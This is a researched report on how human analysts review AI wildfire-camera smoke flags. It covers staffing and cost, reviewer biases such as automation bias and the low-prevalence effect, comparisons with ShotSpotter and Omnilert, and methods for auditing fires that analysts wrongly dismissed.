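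Pano starts requiring fire experience at its second review. The staff who decide which alerts matter to utilities must have fought wildland fires and either worked in fire dispatch or used tools such as mapping in wildfire operations. They consider the weather, the terrain, what could burn and how close the fire is to the customer's equipment, and they separate routine burning from fires that need action. The job is remote shift work, including weekends and holidays, and pays $86,505 to $106,650 a year. Pano AI was hiring two people for it in August 2026. Together they would work at most 80 hours a week, less than half the 168 hours needed to staff one position around the clock, although others may already do the job.

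ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, said there would always be "a subject matter expert, a firefighter" between the AI's detection and the alert, in a podcast quoted in All Things FirstNet's *How AI Wildfire Detection Helps First Responders Find Fires Faster*. At CAL FIRE's emergency command centers, this person usually has other work as well. The Grass Valley center processes more than 85,000 emergency calls a year, according to USC Story Space, which averages out to nearly ten an hour.

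A dispatcher who is talking to a caller can't properly study a flag, so the flag waits even if no others are in the queue. At the 78-second average, ten calls an hour would occupy one person for about 13 minutes, which leaves plenty of time on an ordinary day. On a hot, windy afternoon, calls and flags may both multiply, and the dispatcher also has to keep track of crews already out.

The software can still save staff time overall. Before it arrived, operators at some command centers had more than 20 cameras to turn by hand. Nathan Menth, a former fire captain at Grass Valley, said that AI gave the center its "staffing hours back". This is plausible, since reviewing a few dozen flags takes much less time than watching 20 cameras all day, but neither Menth nor CAL FIRE has given a figure for the time saved.

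Many emergency call centers would have trouble finding extra people. In a survey described in the U.S. Fire Administration's *new survey offers insight on the 911 profession* (2023), 82% of 911 centers reported being understaffed, and 74% of respondents reported burnout at their centers. The survey covered 911 centers in general, so conditions at CAL FIRE's centers may be better or worse. An agency that adds flag review to a dispatcher's job should at least decide who reviews the flags when the phones are busy.

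### What the review costs

Pano reportedly charges around $50,000 a year per camera, which covers fire risk analysis as well as review. At that price, the utility Xcel Energy would pay about $6.3 million a year for the 126 cameras that Pineda and Peterson say it has in Colorado. APS would pay about $2 million a year for its roughly 40 cameras and $3.6 million once it had the 71 it planned. Actual contracts may differ, and Pano doesn't publish how much of the price goes toward review.

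As a rough estimate, the 4.9 people needed to fill one seat would cost about $470,000 a year before benefits, at the middle of the pay range for Pano's second reviewers. A utility with 40 cameras that filled two seats itself would spend about $23,500 per camera on salaries each year, which is nearly half of Pano's price and doesn't include the cameras. A vendor with 1,400 cameras and 20 seats would spend about $6,700 per camera.

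Contract staff abroad could cost much less. Flatworld Solutions advertises call center services from $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for a seat filled around the clock. Twenty of those seats would cost the same vendor about $1,250 per camera a year. Camera review probably costs more, because $10 is a starting price for a different service and leaves out the vendor's own supervisors and software. Even at twice that rate, a third analyst for foggy mornings would add about $125 per camera a year.

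## Why reviewers make mistakes, including automation bias

A third analyst shortens the queue, but even an analyst with time to spare can confirm a patch of fog as smoke or dismiss a real fire. Psychologists have studied four causes of such mistakes in other jobs where people check a machine's output or look for something rare. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on any of them with wildfire camera reviewers. The evidence comes mainly from radiologists and laboratory volunteers, and some of their tasks resemble smoke review much more closely than others.

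| Cause | Likely mistake at a verification center |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Confirming a false flag, or not checking cameras that have no flag |
| Loss of trust after false alarms | Dismissing a real flag, or taking longer to confirm it |
| Low-prevalence effect | Dismissing faint smoke because real smoke is so rare |
| Vigilance decline | Overlooking smoke late in a watch |

Automation bias can make an analyst too ready to accept a flag, while distrust of the AI and the rarity of real smoke can make the same analyst too ready to reject one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the center's flags are right.

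### Agreeing with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

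| Readers' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

The effect is probably smaller in smoke review when most flags are false. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas an analyst in the imaginary network of 1,000 cameras sees 72 false flags for each real one and soon learns not to confirm a flag just because the software raised it. Automation bias is a greater danger when most alerts are correct. Over 90% of vendor-confirmed alerts were accurate in the 2021 Pano pilot, so a dispatcher who receives such alerts has good reason to trust them and little practice in questioning them.

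A high confidence score may also sway an analyst who would otherwise reject the flag. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had revised their judgments after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An analyst may likewise feel surer after seeing a score of 90% without having noticed anything new in the image.

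Automation bias also affects what analysts do when the software flags nothing. Almost every unflagged image is free of smoke, so an analyst who checked a few at random would hardly ever find a fire and would soon have little reason to continue. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found that this kind of complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. That describes a dispatcher at an ECC, who also answers calls and tracks crews, better than a vendor's analyst, whose main job is to check flags.

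### Losing trust after false alarms

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They gave 32 students two jobs at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, pressing a key when its value went out of range. This happened in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group worked without an alarm, and the others had one of three kinds:

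- a perfect alarm
- an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded 32 times for nothing
- an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures

Students with the false-alarm-prone device still accepted 93% of its true alarms, compared with 96% for the perfect device. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect device, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm.

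The slower response is acceptable in smoke review because reviewers are supposed to check a detection before agreeing with it. The more worrying result is that people did worse with frequent false alarms than with no alarm. The size of this effect is uncertain, though, because each group had only about eight students.

Analysts at a verification center could distrust alarms more than the students in the experiment did. Of the 72 alarms from the experiment's false-alarm-prone device, 40 (56%) were real, compared with 1.4% of flags in the imaginary network. The students also knew at once when they had rejected a real alarm, because their screen flashed green or red after every trial, while an analyst who dismisses a real fire may hear about it hours later or never.

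By contrast, students using the alarm that missed most failures caught nearly all the failures it missed, going along with its silence in only 5% of those trials. They knew the device would miss some failures, and it missed so many that checking was worthwhile. People who know where a smoke model is weak, for instance in haze or against a pale sky, may likewise keep checking those views. A center can tell its analysts which views these are without changing the software.

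### Looking for something rare

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task, run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which the share of targets that people missed quadrupled when the proportion of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory studies where at most one image in ten contains one.

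Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study, cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards. Airport screeners can miss as many as 95% of targets, but this figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in smoke review, because screeners search for things people have tried to hide.

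Part of the problem may be habit. A person who keeps answering "no" can start to do so too quickly, before finding the target. An analyst who has just dismissed 70 patches of fog with the same key could easily dismiss the next flag before looking at an earlier frame. People may also demand more evidence before saying "yes", which *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion shift.

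Of the four bodies of research, the work on screening is the closest to smoke review. Wolfe notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that screening experts examine complex images that stay in view until they choose to move on. A flag also stays on an analyst's screen until the analyst moves on. The red box makes the task easier than a baggage search, but the software has already mistaken the false flags for smoke, so they are harder to reject than an ordinary suitcase.

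The software reduces the problem by removing most of the empty images. In the imaginary network, only 10 of 720,000 images show a new fire, but 10 of the 730 flags do. That is about 1.4%, close to the 1% condition in the baggage experiment. The effect should be small at a desk where most flags are real, as they were in CAL FIRE's early count.

Making the software more sensitive can therefore cause a vendor to miss more fires. Suppose one setting flags 90% of visible fires, one flag in ten is a real fire, and analysts accept 95% of the real ones. Together, the software and analysts catch 85.5% of visible fires. A more sensitive setting flags 95% of the fires, but only one flag in 100 is real, and analysts accept 88% of those. The share caught drops to 83.6%, even though the software itself misses half as many fires. These acceptance rates are invented, but Pano, which deliberately uses a sensitive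 setting, could measure its own at several settings.

A center would have trouble telling from its records whether analysts dismiss real smoke because it is rare or because they distrust the software, since both effects grow as false alarms increase. A test could separate the two by showing analysts the same images with and without the software's red box. If they rejected real smoke more often with the box, distrust would be the more likely explanation.

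### Watching for hours

Attention declines during a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, observers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

Mackworth's result applies best to people who watch live feeds for smoke the software missed, as Flatworld Solutions' staff do for their unnamed client. It applies less well to flag review because Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, whereas a flag stays in place until somebody opens it. A lapse of attention is therefore more likely to delay the review than to cause a missed fire. The danger is that a tired analyst opens the flag, barely looks and dismisses it.

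Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and tracked when their minds wandered. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of smoke, an analyst might dismiss fewer fires after a break, even though real fires are just as rare among the flags as before. But the participants came from the general public, and an analyst who knows that a town may burn could be better at staying alert.

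### Gunshot reviewers who overrule the algorithm

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system from the company now called SoundThinking, works much like a vendor's smoke review. Microphones pick up a loud sound, an algorithm classifies it, and an employee at a review center decides whether it was gunfire. Police get an alert only if the employee decides it was. The company left this check to police and 911 dispatchers for years before adding its own reviewers in 2011, according to the Associated Press article *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* (January 2023).

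The company said in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. So they don't accept everything it produces, but the figure doesn't show how often they were right to overrule it. If the algorithm misclassified 15% of sounds, reviewers could be right every time they overruled it and still miss a third of its errors. If it misclassified only 2%, at least four of every five reversals would be mistakes.

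In a Chicago murder case, ShotSpotter's algorithm classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors charged Michael Williams partly on the basis of ShotSpotter data, and he spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The dismissal doesn't establish what the sound was, but the relabeling shows that a reviewer can reject even a very confident score, which is the opposite of automation bias.

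ShotSpotter's reviewers work under pressure to be quick and definite. The company aims to classify each sound in less than a minute, and New York's police asked it not to send alerts marked "probable gunfire". Experts told the Associated Press that this could push reviewers to call doubtful sounds gunshots. Analysts at a smoke center would also be forced to decide on doubtful flags if they couldn't choose to keep watching. If the center's customers complained mostly about false alarms, the analysts would probably dismiss the doubtful flags.

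A contract can push reviewers the same way. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* describes how the police measured ShotSpotter's performance. They divided the number of alerts by the total of alerts, shootings the system never detected, and shootings that reviewers or software wrongly dismissed. Under this formula, false alerts raise the company's score. In January 2022, Manhattan had 102 alerts, 18 undetected shootings and two wrong dismissals, for a score of 84%. Another 50 false alerts would have raised it to 88%. A smoke-detection vendor whose contract penalized only false alerts would have the opposite incentive, to dismiss doubtful detections.

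The same audit allows a rough estimate of how often ShotSpotter dismisses real gunfire. No smoke center seems to have published an equivalent figure for fires. The monthly counts for Manhattan in 2022 add up to 1,518 alerts and 57 wrong dismissals. If every alert was real gunfire, ShotSpotter dismissed about 4% of the shootings its microphones picked up. But police confirmed only 17% to 20% of alerts citywide in two months sampled that year. If only that share of the Manhattan alerts was real, the dismissal rate was 16% to 18%. The true rate may lie between these figures, because police didn't always find evidence of real gunfire. It could also be higher, because the 57 include only shootings that police learned about in some other way.

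### The canceled gun alert in Baltimore County

Police can respond to a false alarm even after reviewers have canceled it. This happened on October 20, 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where software from the company Omnilert searches camera footage for guns. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags and pass some of it to the school district. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

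| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The student in the image, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, he and three friends say that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that the officers had not seen the cancellation.

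Omnilert's reviewers made the first human mistake by passing on a false flag, which the district's own reviewers corrected within two minutes. Newsweek's Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Maryland's inspector general for education found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to police. If both rates describe the same period, 10,000 flags would have produced 400 alerts, fewer than four of which needed police. The rest weren't all errors, because some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

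The failure came afterward, when the principal treated the notification as a live threat. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received it, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The district says staff outside its safety office receive these notices only for awareness. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after talking to the police.

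According to the lawsuit, the principal also sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. A screenshot doesn't update when someone cancels the alert, so the recipient can't tell from it that the alert was canceled. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of by text, and that the district review how many people receive them.

Smoke alerts also go out by text to several organizations at once. If an analyst withdraws an alert after identifying a planned burn, the original message should change to show this, because a separate correction is easy to miss. A dispatcher who gets an alert secondhand should call the verification center to ask whether it is still active, which might take 30 seconds. The call could prevent an unnecessary trip, or keep a fire from being ignored if an analyst dismissed the smoke and then confirmed it, but the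 dispatcher saw only the dismissal.

### What the countermeasures cost

The table shows the estimated extra work four countermeasures would create in the imaginary network, where analysts spend about nine hours a day on 730 flags and correctly dismiss about 713 of them. The seconds per flag are assumptions.

| Countermeasure | Assumption | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score until the analyst has judged | 5 s per flag, plus 30 s for the one in ten where score and judgment disagree | 1.6 hours |
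| Second reader for every dismissal | 45 s each | 8.9 hours |
| Second reader for one dismissal in ten | 45 s each | 0.9 hours |
| Half-hour watches | Two-minute handovers | 1.6 hours per seat |
| Reason chosen from a menu | 5 s per dismissal | 1 hour |
| Reason typed in a sentence | 20 s per dismissal | 4 hours |

Experiments give some support for hiding the score. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants interpreted images on their own, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. These losses are far smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, where readers saw a suggestion while rating each image. The images and the form of the advice also differed, so the timing of the advice may explain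 only part of the gap.

By those figures, seeing the AI's output helps on balance if it is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. In the imaginary network, 1.4% of flags are right. If nearly every flag gets a high smoke score, the center might do better to hide the score. A score that is usually low on false flags would be more useful.

ShotSpotter stopped showing its reviewers the algorithm's confidence rating in June 2022. The company said it wanted them to prioritize evidence more closely linked to accurate review, but it doesn't seem to have published accuracy figures from before and after the change. A smoke center can hide the score from analysts and still use it to sort the queue, but analysts may guess that the flags at the top scored highest.

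Hiding the score makes flags wait longer on busy days. At 60 flags an hour, raising the average review time from 45 to 53 seconds would increase the wait from 135 seconds to about 400 with one analyst, and from about 7 seconds to 13 with two.

Having a second reader check dismissals does not delay dispatch to fires that the first analyst confirms. In the earlier example of a season with 200 visible fires, analysts wrongly dismissed nine. Suppose a second reader independently reviews everything they dismissed and accepts 60% of the real fires and 2% of the false flags. The center recovers about five fires, and combined recall rises from 85.5% to about 88%. It also sends out 35 more false alerts, which lowers precision from 83% to about 71%. These false alerts may well be a bigger burden than the extra reading, which takes about 22 hours over the whole season.

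The second reader needs to judge without knowing the first decision. When Wolfe and colleagues had people search in pairs, the pairs didn't find more of the rare targets. A reader who is given only flags that a colleague has knowingly rejected also faces an even rarer target, since in the example 0.5% of the dismissed flags were real, compared with 9% of the original ones. Returning dismissed flags to the ordinary queue without a label would raise the share of real ones to about 5%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test images didn't improve sensitivity over having two readers, which favors the second reader but doesn't show how much one would help with smoke.

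If the center doesn't have time to review every dismissal a second time, it can recheck only the doubtful ones, such as a flag that the software raised twice at the same spot or one with a high score that the analyst rejected in five seconds. Rechecking one in ten at random would save the same amount of time but catch only about a tenth of the fires that a full second review would catch.

Short watches have the weakest evidence for this kind of work, because the classic studies used signals that disappeared. They are still easy to arrange if two analysts can trade flag review for other duties every half hour. At each handover, though, the outgoing analyst may forget to mention smoke that needs another look.

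Analysts might spend some of that time practicing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only one improved the detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. At the start of a shift, an analyst could judge 20 old flags, half of them real, in about 15 minutes. The bursts also produced more false alarms in the experiments, so a center that adopted them should expect a few more unnecessary alerts.

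Requiring a reason for each dismissal seems to be untested in smoke review. Wolfe's group also tried forcing people to answer more slowly, which didn't help, so a reason that only adds a few seconds probably won't either. The reason has to make the analyst look at something. Entering "known stack" with a link to its place on the map requires a check, as does writing "cloud, drifted free of the ridge by the next frame". If "fog" is at the top of a menu, a tired analyst can choose it with one click without looking at the image.

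A center could test these measures on its own analysts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists judge the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans included a false AI finding. Analysts could similarly judge archived flags once with the score and once without, but they would need more than 20 flags to keep smoke as rare as it is at work. If 1.4% of flags show real smoke, a set with just ten real fires needs about 730 flags, or nine hours of review per analyst in each round.

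## How missed and wrongly dismissed fires are found and counted

CAL FIRE counted 7,553 wildfires in its jurisdiction in 2024. The state's cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before anyone called 911, deputy chief Brian York told Rogers. That is 22% of all the fires, but the system's recall, the share of visible fires it detected, can't be calculated from these figures. Mountains and canyons hide some fires from the cameras, and CAL FIRE hasn't said how many of the other 5,885 were in view. Those 5,885 probably also include any fires that analysts wrongly dismissed, which the published total doesn't count separately.

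### What the published counts include

The figures for 2025 are larger and harder to interpret. CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue said in Business Wire's *Statewide Camera Network and AI Advance Early Wildfire Detection Across California* that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires that year, more than half of them before any 911 report. That would mean over 1,800 early alerts, but SeLegue told the Boston public radio station WBUR that the cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them.

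CAL FIRE doesn't appear to have explained the difference. "More than half" may refer to a smaller total. If 915 were half of the fires the cameras detected, the total would be about 1,830, not far above the 1,668 of the year before. The 3,600 might then include fires that somebody else reported first and staff later watched on camera. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* describes the figure in this looser way, as incidents where the network "supported response efforts", but Jacobs writes in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* that the platform flagged them. New cameras can't explain much of a doubling in one year, because the network grew by only about a sixth between August 2023 and the late summer of 2025.

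Axios reports a similar number of early detections in California for 2025, more than 900, but credits the ALERTWest platform. The two networks share some cameras, so adding the figures could count some fires twice.

Pano AI counted 725 wildfires in the United States in 2025, according to Pineda and Peterson. In a June press release, Pano AI (2026) said it had alerted on 735 vegetation fires and that its alert was the first known one more than half the time. The extra ten might be fires abroad or later additions. Pano hasn't published how many fires burned within view of its cameras, so neither number can be compared with a total.

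Each fire detected before a 911 call counts as one early detection, even if the lead is very short. Pano detected the Round Fire in northern California at 1:14 p.m. on Labor Day 2021, and someone called it in at 1:15, according to slides by EPRI (2021). *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026) describes a fire near Fresno that a camera spotted 20 minutes before the first call.

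CAL FIRE's descriptions of "early" differ slightly. York said the cameras detected the 636 fires in 2024 before any person called 911, while SeLegue told the Santa Barbara Independent that the detections came before anyone created an event in the computer-aided dispatch system. A dispatcher normally creates that event after answering the phone, so under SeLegue's definition, a flag that arrived while the first caller was still talking could count as early.

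None of these figures measures how many real fires analysts dismissed. In August 2023, when CAL FIRE's software was new, the agency had no comprehensive report on it, and ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, thought the sample was too small to draw conclusions from, according to Gulf News' *Platform relies on 1,038 cameras put up by public agencies*. The sample is much larger now, but the published numbers are still mainly counts of successes.

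### The nine-day test in 2019

Govil and colleagues published an unusually complete account of what happened to their software's detections. Their system scanned images from 65 cameras in Southern California from October 23 to 31, 2019, a period that included several days of high fire danger.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Images scanned | 184,160 |
| Squares scored within those images | 13,568,602 |
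| Squares scoring above 0.5 | 5,273 |
| Images with a square above its adjusted threshold | 1,873 |
| Notifications after removing repeats | 494 |
| Notifications showing smoke from real fires | 103 |

Of the 494 notifications, 103 (21%) showed real fires, and some of those showed the same fire from different cameras. The other 391 were counted as false, about 43 a day across the network. Volunteers from the Forest Fire Lookout Association reviewed the notifications and alerted fire agencies to new fires. If a volunteer mistook faint smoke for haze, a real fire may have been counted as a false notification.

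The test produced no count of missed fires, as Dewangan and colleagues later pointed out. The researchers may have focused on false alarms because CAL FIRE and some local agencies had tried an earlier system, ForestWatch, and abandoned it over its high rate of false detections.

One method the researchers used to reduce false alarms could have hidden fires. If a square had scored high at about the same time of day during the previous three days, the software raised the threshold for that square to halfway between that score and 1. Fog that scored 0.4 on Monday would raise Tuesday's threshold to 0.7, so real smoke that scored 0.65 there would not trigger a notification. The adjustment cut false positives by 30%, but the paper doesn't report how much real smoke it suppressed. It could also affect a fire that a reviewer had already dismissed, because smoke that scored 0.9 one afternoon would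 have to score above 0.95 at the same hour the next day.

On a separate set of hand-picked images, the software recognized 86 of 100 that contained smoke. This result doesn't measure recall in the field, because the researchers deliberately included difficult images and took them from the same fires as some of the training images. The median detection delay in the field was 13.5 minutes, counting only the fires the system caught.

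To collect training images, the team had already taken the times and places of past fires from CAL FIRE's records, worked out which cameras might have had a view, and asked volunteers to search the archived images for smoke. The same search over the nine days of the test would have found many of the missed fires.

### Matching fire records to the cameras

An audit has to start from a list of fires, because a missed fire has no flag to examine and a search of random unflagged images would rarely find one. Most of the list comes from dispatch records and the state's fire database, and a utility can add fires its own equipment started.

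Satellites can help find missed fires, but they miss some too. Govil and colleagues looked for 26 fires in images from a geostationary satellite, and seven never became hot enough to show a color change. One fire they couldn't detect this way grew to more than 100 acres (40 hectares).

For each fire, the auditor uses a terrain model to find the cameras that might have had a line of sight, then looks through their archived images for smoke. The search should begin well before the official start time. The 2018 Holy Fire shows why:

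| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:05 p.m. | Smoke first visible in a camera image |
| 1:09 p.m. | First image in which Govil's software could detect it |
| 1:17 p.m. | First 911 call |
| 1:20 p.m. | Start time in CAL FIRE's database |

Nobody was running the software on live images that day. If a center had flagged the smoke at 1:09 and an analyst had dismissed it, an auditor who searched only from 1:20 onward would have missed the dismissal. Starting the search half an hour before the recorded time would be safer.

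The auditor then checks the center's log for flags from those cameras. A flag from a single camera may give only a bearing, so the auditor looks for dismissed flags whose bearing passes close to the fire. Some will match by chance, such as a flag for fog on a ridge in front of a fire that nobody could yet see, so a person has to look at the image before counting the flag as a wrongly dismissed fire.

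Hindsight makes smoke easier to find, as it did for the expert who labeled the FIgLib images. An auditor who traces a plume back from later frames will blame analysts for missing smoke that hardly anyone would have recognized at the time. It helps to give a second person only the frames and cameras the original analyst had, mixed with ordinary false flags, and record that person's decision separately.

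The last step is to sort the fires into categories. The numbers in this table are invented, for a season with 400 recorded fires.

| Outcome | What the auditor finds | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Not visible | No smoke in any camera's images | 160 |
| Visible but not flagged | Smoke in the images, but no flag in time | 36 |
| Flagged but dismissed | A flag and an analyst's dismissal | 14 |
| Confirmed but not acted on | An alert, but no timely response or recorded reason for withholding one | 4 |
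| Confirmed and acted on | An alert and a response | 186 |

Of the 400 fires, 240 were visible. The software flagged 204 of these (85%), and analysts accepted 190 of the 204 (93%), so the combined recall was 79%. Dividing the 190 confirmed fires by all 400 gives 48%, which could mislead readers about the system's performance because it counts the 160 fires that were never visible.

Another camera might have caught some of the 160. Preventing cases like the four alerts that nobody acted on requires a better handoff between the center and the fire agency. Even in this fairly large example, the dismissal rate is uncertain. Fourteen of 204 is about 7%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from 4% to 11%.

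Some fires could be counted in more than one row. SmokeyNet completely missed the De Luz Fire of September 2020 when Dewangan and colleagues tested it on archived images, because the smoke was directly behind a transmission tower. They counted this as a software failure, but another auditor might call part of the sequence "not visible". The center should decide how to classify such cases before the audit begins. It also needs a rule for fires that an analyst dismissed once and confirmed later. If the confirmation came within five minutes, counting the fire as found and recording the delay would make more sense than counting it as lost.

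### Rechecking dismissals at random

Fire records leave out fires that nobody reported. A campfire that spread a few meters and went out overnight may never enter any database, even if the software flagged it and an analyst dismissed the alert. To estimate how often this happens, a center can review a random sample of the alerts it dismissed.

The rereader only needs to find out what the smoke was, so they can wait a day to see how it developed. A second reader on shift has to hurry because they might still catch a fire the first reader missed.

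Wrongly dismissed fires are hard to count by sampling because they are so rare among the dismissals. In the imaginary network of 1,000 cameras, analysts dismiss about 21,400 flags in a 30-day month. Rereading 1,000 of them at 45 seconds each would take about 12.5 hours. If the rereader found no fires, the month's dismissals could still plausibly include about 60, or a fifth of the 300 fires the software flags each month.

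To be reasonably sure that it had wrongly dismissed fewer than 15 fires, or 5% of the flagged fires, the center would have to recheck almost 3,900 dismissals and find no fires among them. That would take about 48 hours of work.

It is more efficient to concentrate on the dismissals most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the month's dismissals had high scores or came from a spot that the software flagged more than once. The center rechecks all of these and finds eight real fires. It also rechecks 2,000 of the other 20,400 and finds one. Since that is roughly a tenth of the group, the center estimates that the whole group contains about ten fires. This brings the estimate for the month to 18 wrongly dismissed fires, and the rechecking takes 37.5 hours. More than half of the estimate depends on a single fire, so a rise from 18 to 25 the next month would not be good evidence that the analysts'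 work had declined.

Rereading dismissals can't reveal fires that the software never flagged. A center that wants an estimate for the whole chain needs both methods.

### Planting test images

A center can measure its analysts more directly by inserting old flags of known fires into the live queue without telling the analysts which flags are old. If they accept 184 of 200, their acceptance rate is 92%, with a plausible range of about 87% to 95%. It would take 20 days to collect 200 real fires in the imaginary network, and much longer in a small one. The center would also have to find out afterward which of those fires its analysts had wrongly dismissed.

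A center that takes its test images only from fires its analysts confirmed will leave out the smoke they find hardest to recognize. It should draw the images from an audited list of fires that includes those wrongly dismissed, and plant some during fog and near the end of shifts.

A realistic test needs matching footage from every camera that had a view of the original fire, along with the weather from that day. An analyst who sees smoke on one camera may check another. If the second camera shows a live image of a clear valley, the analyst will reasonably dismiss the test, and the center will wrongly record an error. Without these matching records, the center has to limit the tests to places that only one camera can see.

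The system must also stop a confirmed test before it becomes an alert. The simplest way is to tell the analyst it was a test as soon as they decide. This also gives analysts feedback they rarely get from real fires.

Planting two hundred images a month would raise the share of queue items that show real smoke from about 1.4% to 2.3% in the imaginary network. People tend to find targets more often when targets are more common, so the test may make analysts look slightly better than they normally are. A center could reduce this effect by planting fewer images over a longer period.

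Lighting real test fires checks both the software and the analysts. EPRI planned to assess false negatives in the 2021 Pano pilot, but its published results don't include a count of them, even for the test fires. If testers logged each flag and decision, they could tell with little extra work whether the software or an analyst caused each delay or miss.

### When a dismissal becomes a training label

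Developers often use analysts' decisions to improve the software. Govil and colleagues added their system's false detections to its non-smoke training images and retrained the system every few weeks. The first versions had very high false positive rates, but repeating this process made the system much more accurate. Dewangan and colleagues planned to have people check SmokeyNet's predictions on unlabeled images, then use the checked predictions as new training data.

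If an analyst dismisses real smoke, the same process can add the image to the non-smoke training images, and the next version of the software may give similar smoke a lower score. Once the score falls below the threshold, the software stops flagging that kind of smoke, and analysts no longer have a chance to correct the mistake. These fires now count as missed rather than wrongly dismissed, so reviewing dismissals won't reveal them. The false-alarm rate may even improve in the meantime.

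Wrongly dismissed fires are unlikely to be spread evenly across the training data, so they can do harm even though one bad label among thousands probably does little. For example, if 15 of the 21,400 dismissals in a month show real fires, the error rate is only 0.07%. But if only 30 of the month's fires began with faint smoke, and all 15 mistakes came from that group, half of the faint fires would enter the training data with the wrong label. The software would learn to recognize thick smoke correctly but would be trained on contradictory labels for the young fires that a center most wants to catch.

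A developer can reduce labeling errors in the training data by holding dismissed flags for a period, such as a month, before retraining. This gives the center time to match them against fire records and correct the labels. The developer can also leave out images that two readers disagree about, although excluding every doubtful image would remove the hardest cases from training.

Each new version of the model also needs a test on a fixed set of audited fires, including faint ones, that is never used for training. Dewangan and colleagues considered using false positives from their own held-out images to improve SmokeyNet, but noted that they would first have to split the set and leave one part untouched. The test shows the developer whether a version that produces fewer false flags also finds fewer of the faint fires.

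### Documented cases

Well-documented cases of an analyst dismissing a real wildfire are hard to find in public sources. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because records of dismissed detections normally stay inside the center and most news coverage of the cameras describes fires they caught. Failures are more likely to appear in fire agencies' after-action reports and utilities' filings with regulators, but an investigator would have to ask for the camera log to find one.

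The clearest published example is the ten burns that FireWatch's operators dismissed in the Australian trial. Those were planned burns, so the case doesn't show how operators would have treated wildfires.

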